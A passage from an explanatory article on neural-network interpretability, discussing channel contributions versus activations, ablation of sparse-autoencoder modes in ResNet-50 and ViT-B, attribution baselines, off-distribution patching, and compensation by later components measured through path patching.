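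They conclude that only a small subset of channels matters for each decision. But part of the gap between contributions and activations could be arithmetic, because multiplying two uneven sets of numbers tends to give a more uneven one. For example, activations of 1, 2, 1 and 2 have an index of 0.10, and so do effects per unit of 1, 1, 2 and 2. Multiplying them gives contributions of 1, 2, 2 and 4, which have an index of 0.20. Shuffling the effects among the channels would show how much of the measured gap arises this way.

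### Testing contributions by removing channels

Contributions are estimates, so Melander and colleagues checked them by intervention. They first trained sparse autoencoders to find "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and did the same for activations. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the most closely associated mode and either removed its strongest channels or kept only those channels.

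Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely associated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. With only those channels kept, the network could recognise black widows but little else. Across classes, contribution modes identified important channels more reliably than activation modes did, and fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate recognition of the target class.

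Removal was much more effective at block 7 than at block 6. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may begin to represent meaning differently there. In a supplementary comparison, they number the blocks of ResNet-50 from 0 to 15. If they use the same numbering here, block 7 is the first block of the third stage, where the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024. Removing 2% of the channels would then remove about 20 instead of 10, which may explain part of the jump.

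They also used the same validation images to select the modes and to test them. This may make the effects look stronger than they would on new images, but it applies equally to contributions and activations, so the comparison between them is still fair.

Choosing features by activation and choosing them by contribution differed most clearly in ViT-B, a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the residual-stream features of a class's activation mode harmed other classes more than that class, so the features most active for a class could work against it. Removing features chosen by contribution mainly harmed the intended class, and increasingly so with depth.

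### Baselines and unnatural mixtures

An activation's contribution depends on the baseline. If an activation is 5 for the image and each unit of activation adds 2 to the score, its contribution is 10 from a baseline of 0 but only 2 from a baseline of 4. Black-image and blurred-photograph baselines can therefore give different channel rankings.

When we compare a clean image with a perturbed one, the clean image is a natural baseline, and the contributions then add up to the change in the score that the perturbation caused. In the earlier example, the logit difference fell from 4 to −2, so the contributions would add up to −6, and each channel's contribution would estimate its share of the fall. This works because $y$ can be a logit difference as well as a single logit. Melander and colleagues tried the difference between the two highest logits and found contributions about as sparse as before.

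The images between the two endpoints may not resemble any the network was trained on, and patching has a similar problem. Suppose two channels always rise and fall together, so that both are 1 for the clean image and 0 for the perturbed one. Restoring only the first sets them to 1 and 0, a combination no real image produces. If the network still doesn't give the clean image's answer, the later layers may have failed to process the mixture.

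Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in theory and in experiments that widely used interventions often move activations outside their natural range (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). They also adapted a training loss that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. A simpler precaution is to compare the patched activations with those of many real images before interpreting the result.

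### When other components compensate

Other parts of the network can also compensate for a change. In language models, researchers have found backup attention heads that take over when the main ones stop working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components compensated for about 70% of a lost effect. At that rate, disrupting a component that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

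Compensation therefore makes an important component look weak, though usually not irrelevant. Compensation could be one reason deleting a single block from a deep ResNet often does little harm, but the block's correction may also have been small.

Path patching can help separate these explanations. It lets a replacement affect only chosen later components, while the others behave as if nothing had changed. In a ResNet, a researcher could replace one branch output but hold all the later branch outputs at their original values, so the change reaches the classifier only through the skip connections. The logit difference might fall by 2 with the later branches held fixed, but by only 0.6 when they can respond. In that case, the later branches have compensated for 1.4 of the drop. If it falls by 0.6 both times, they haven't compensated overall, and the block's direct effect was small.
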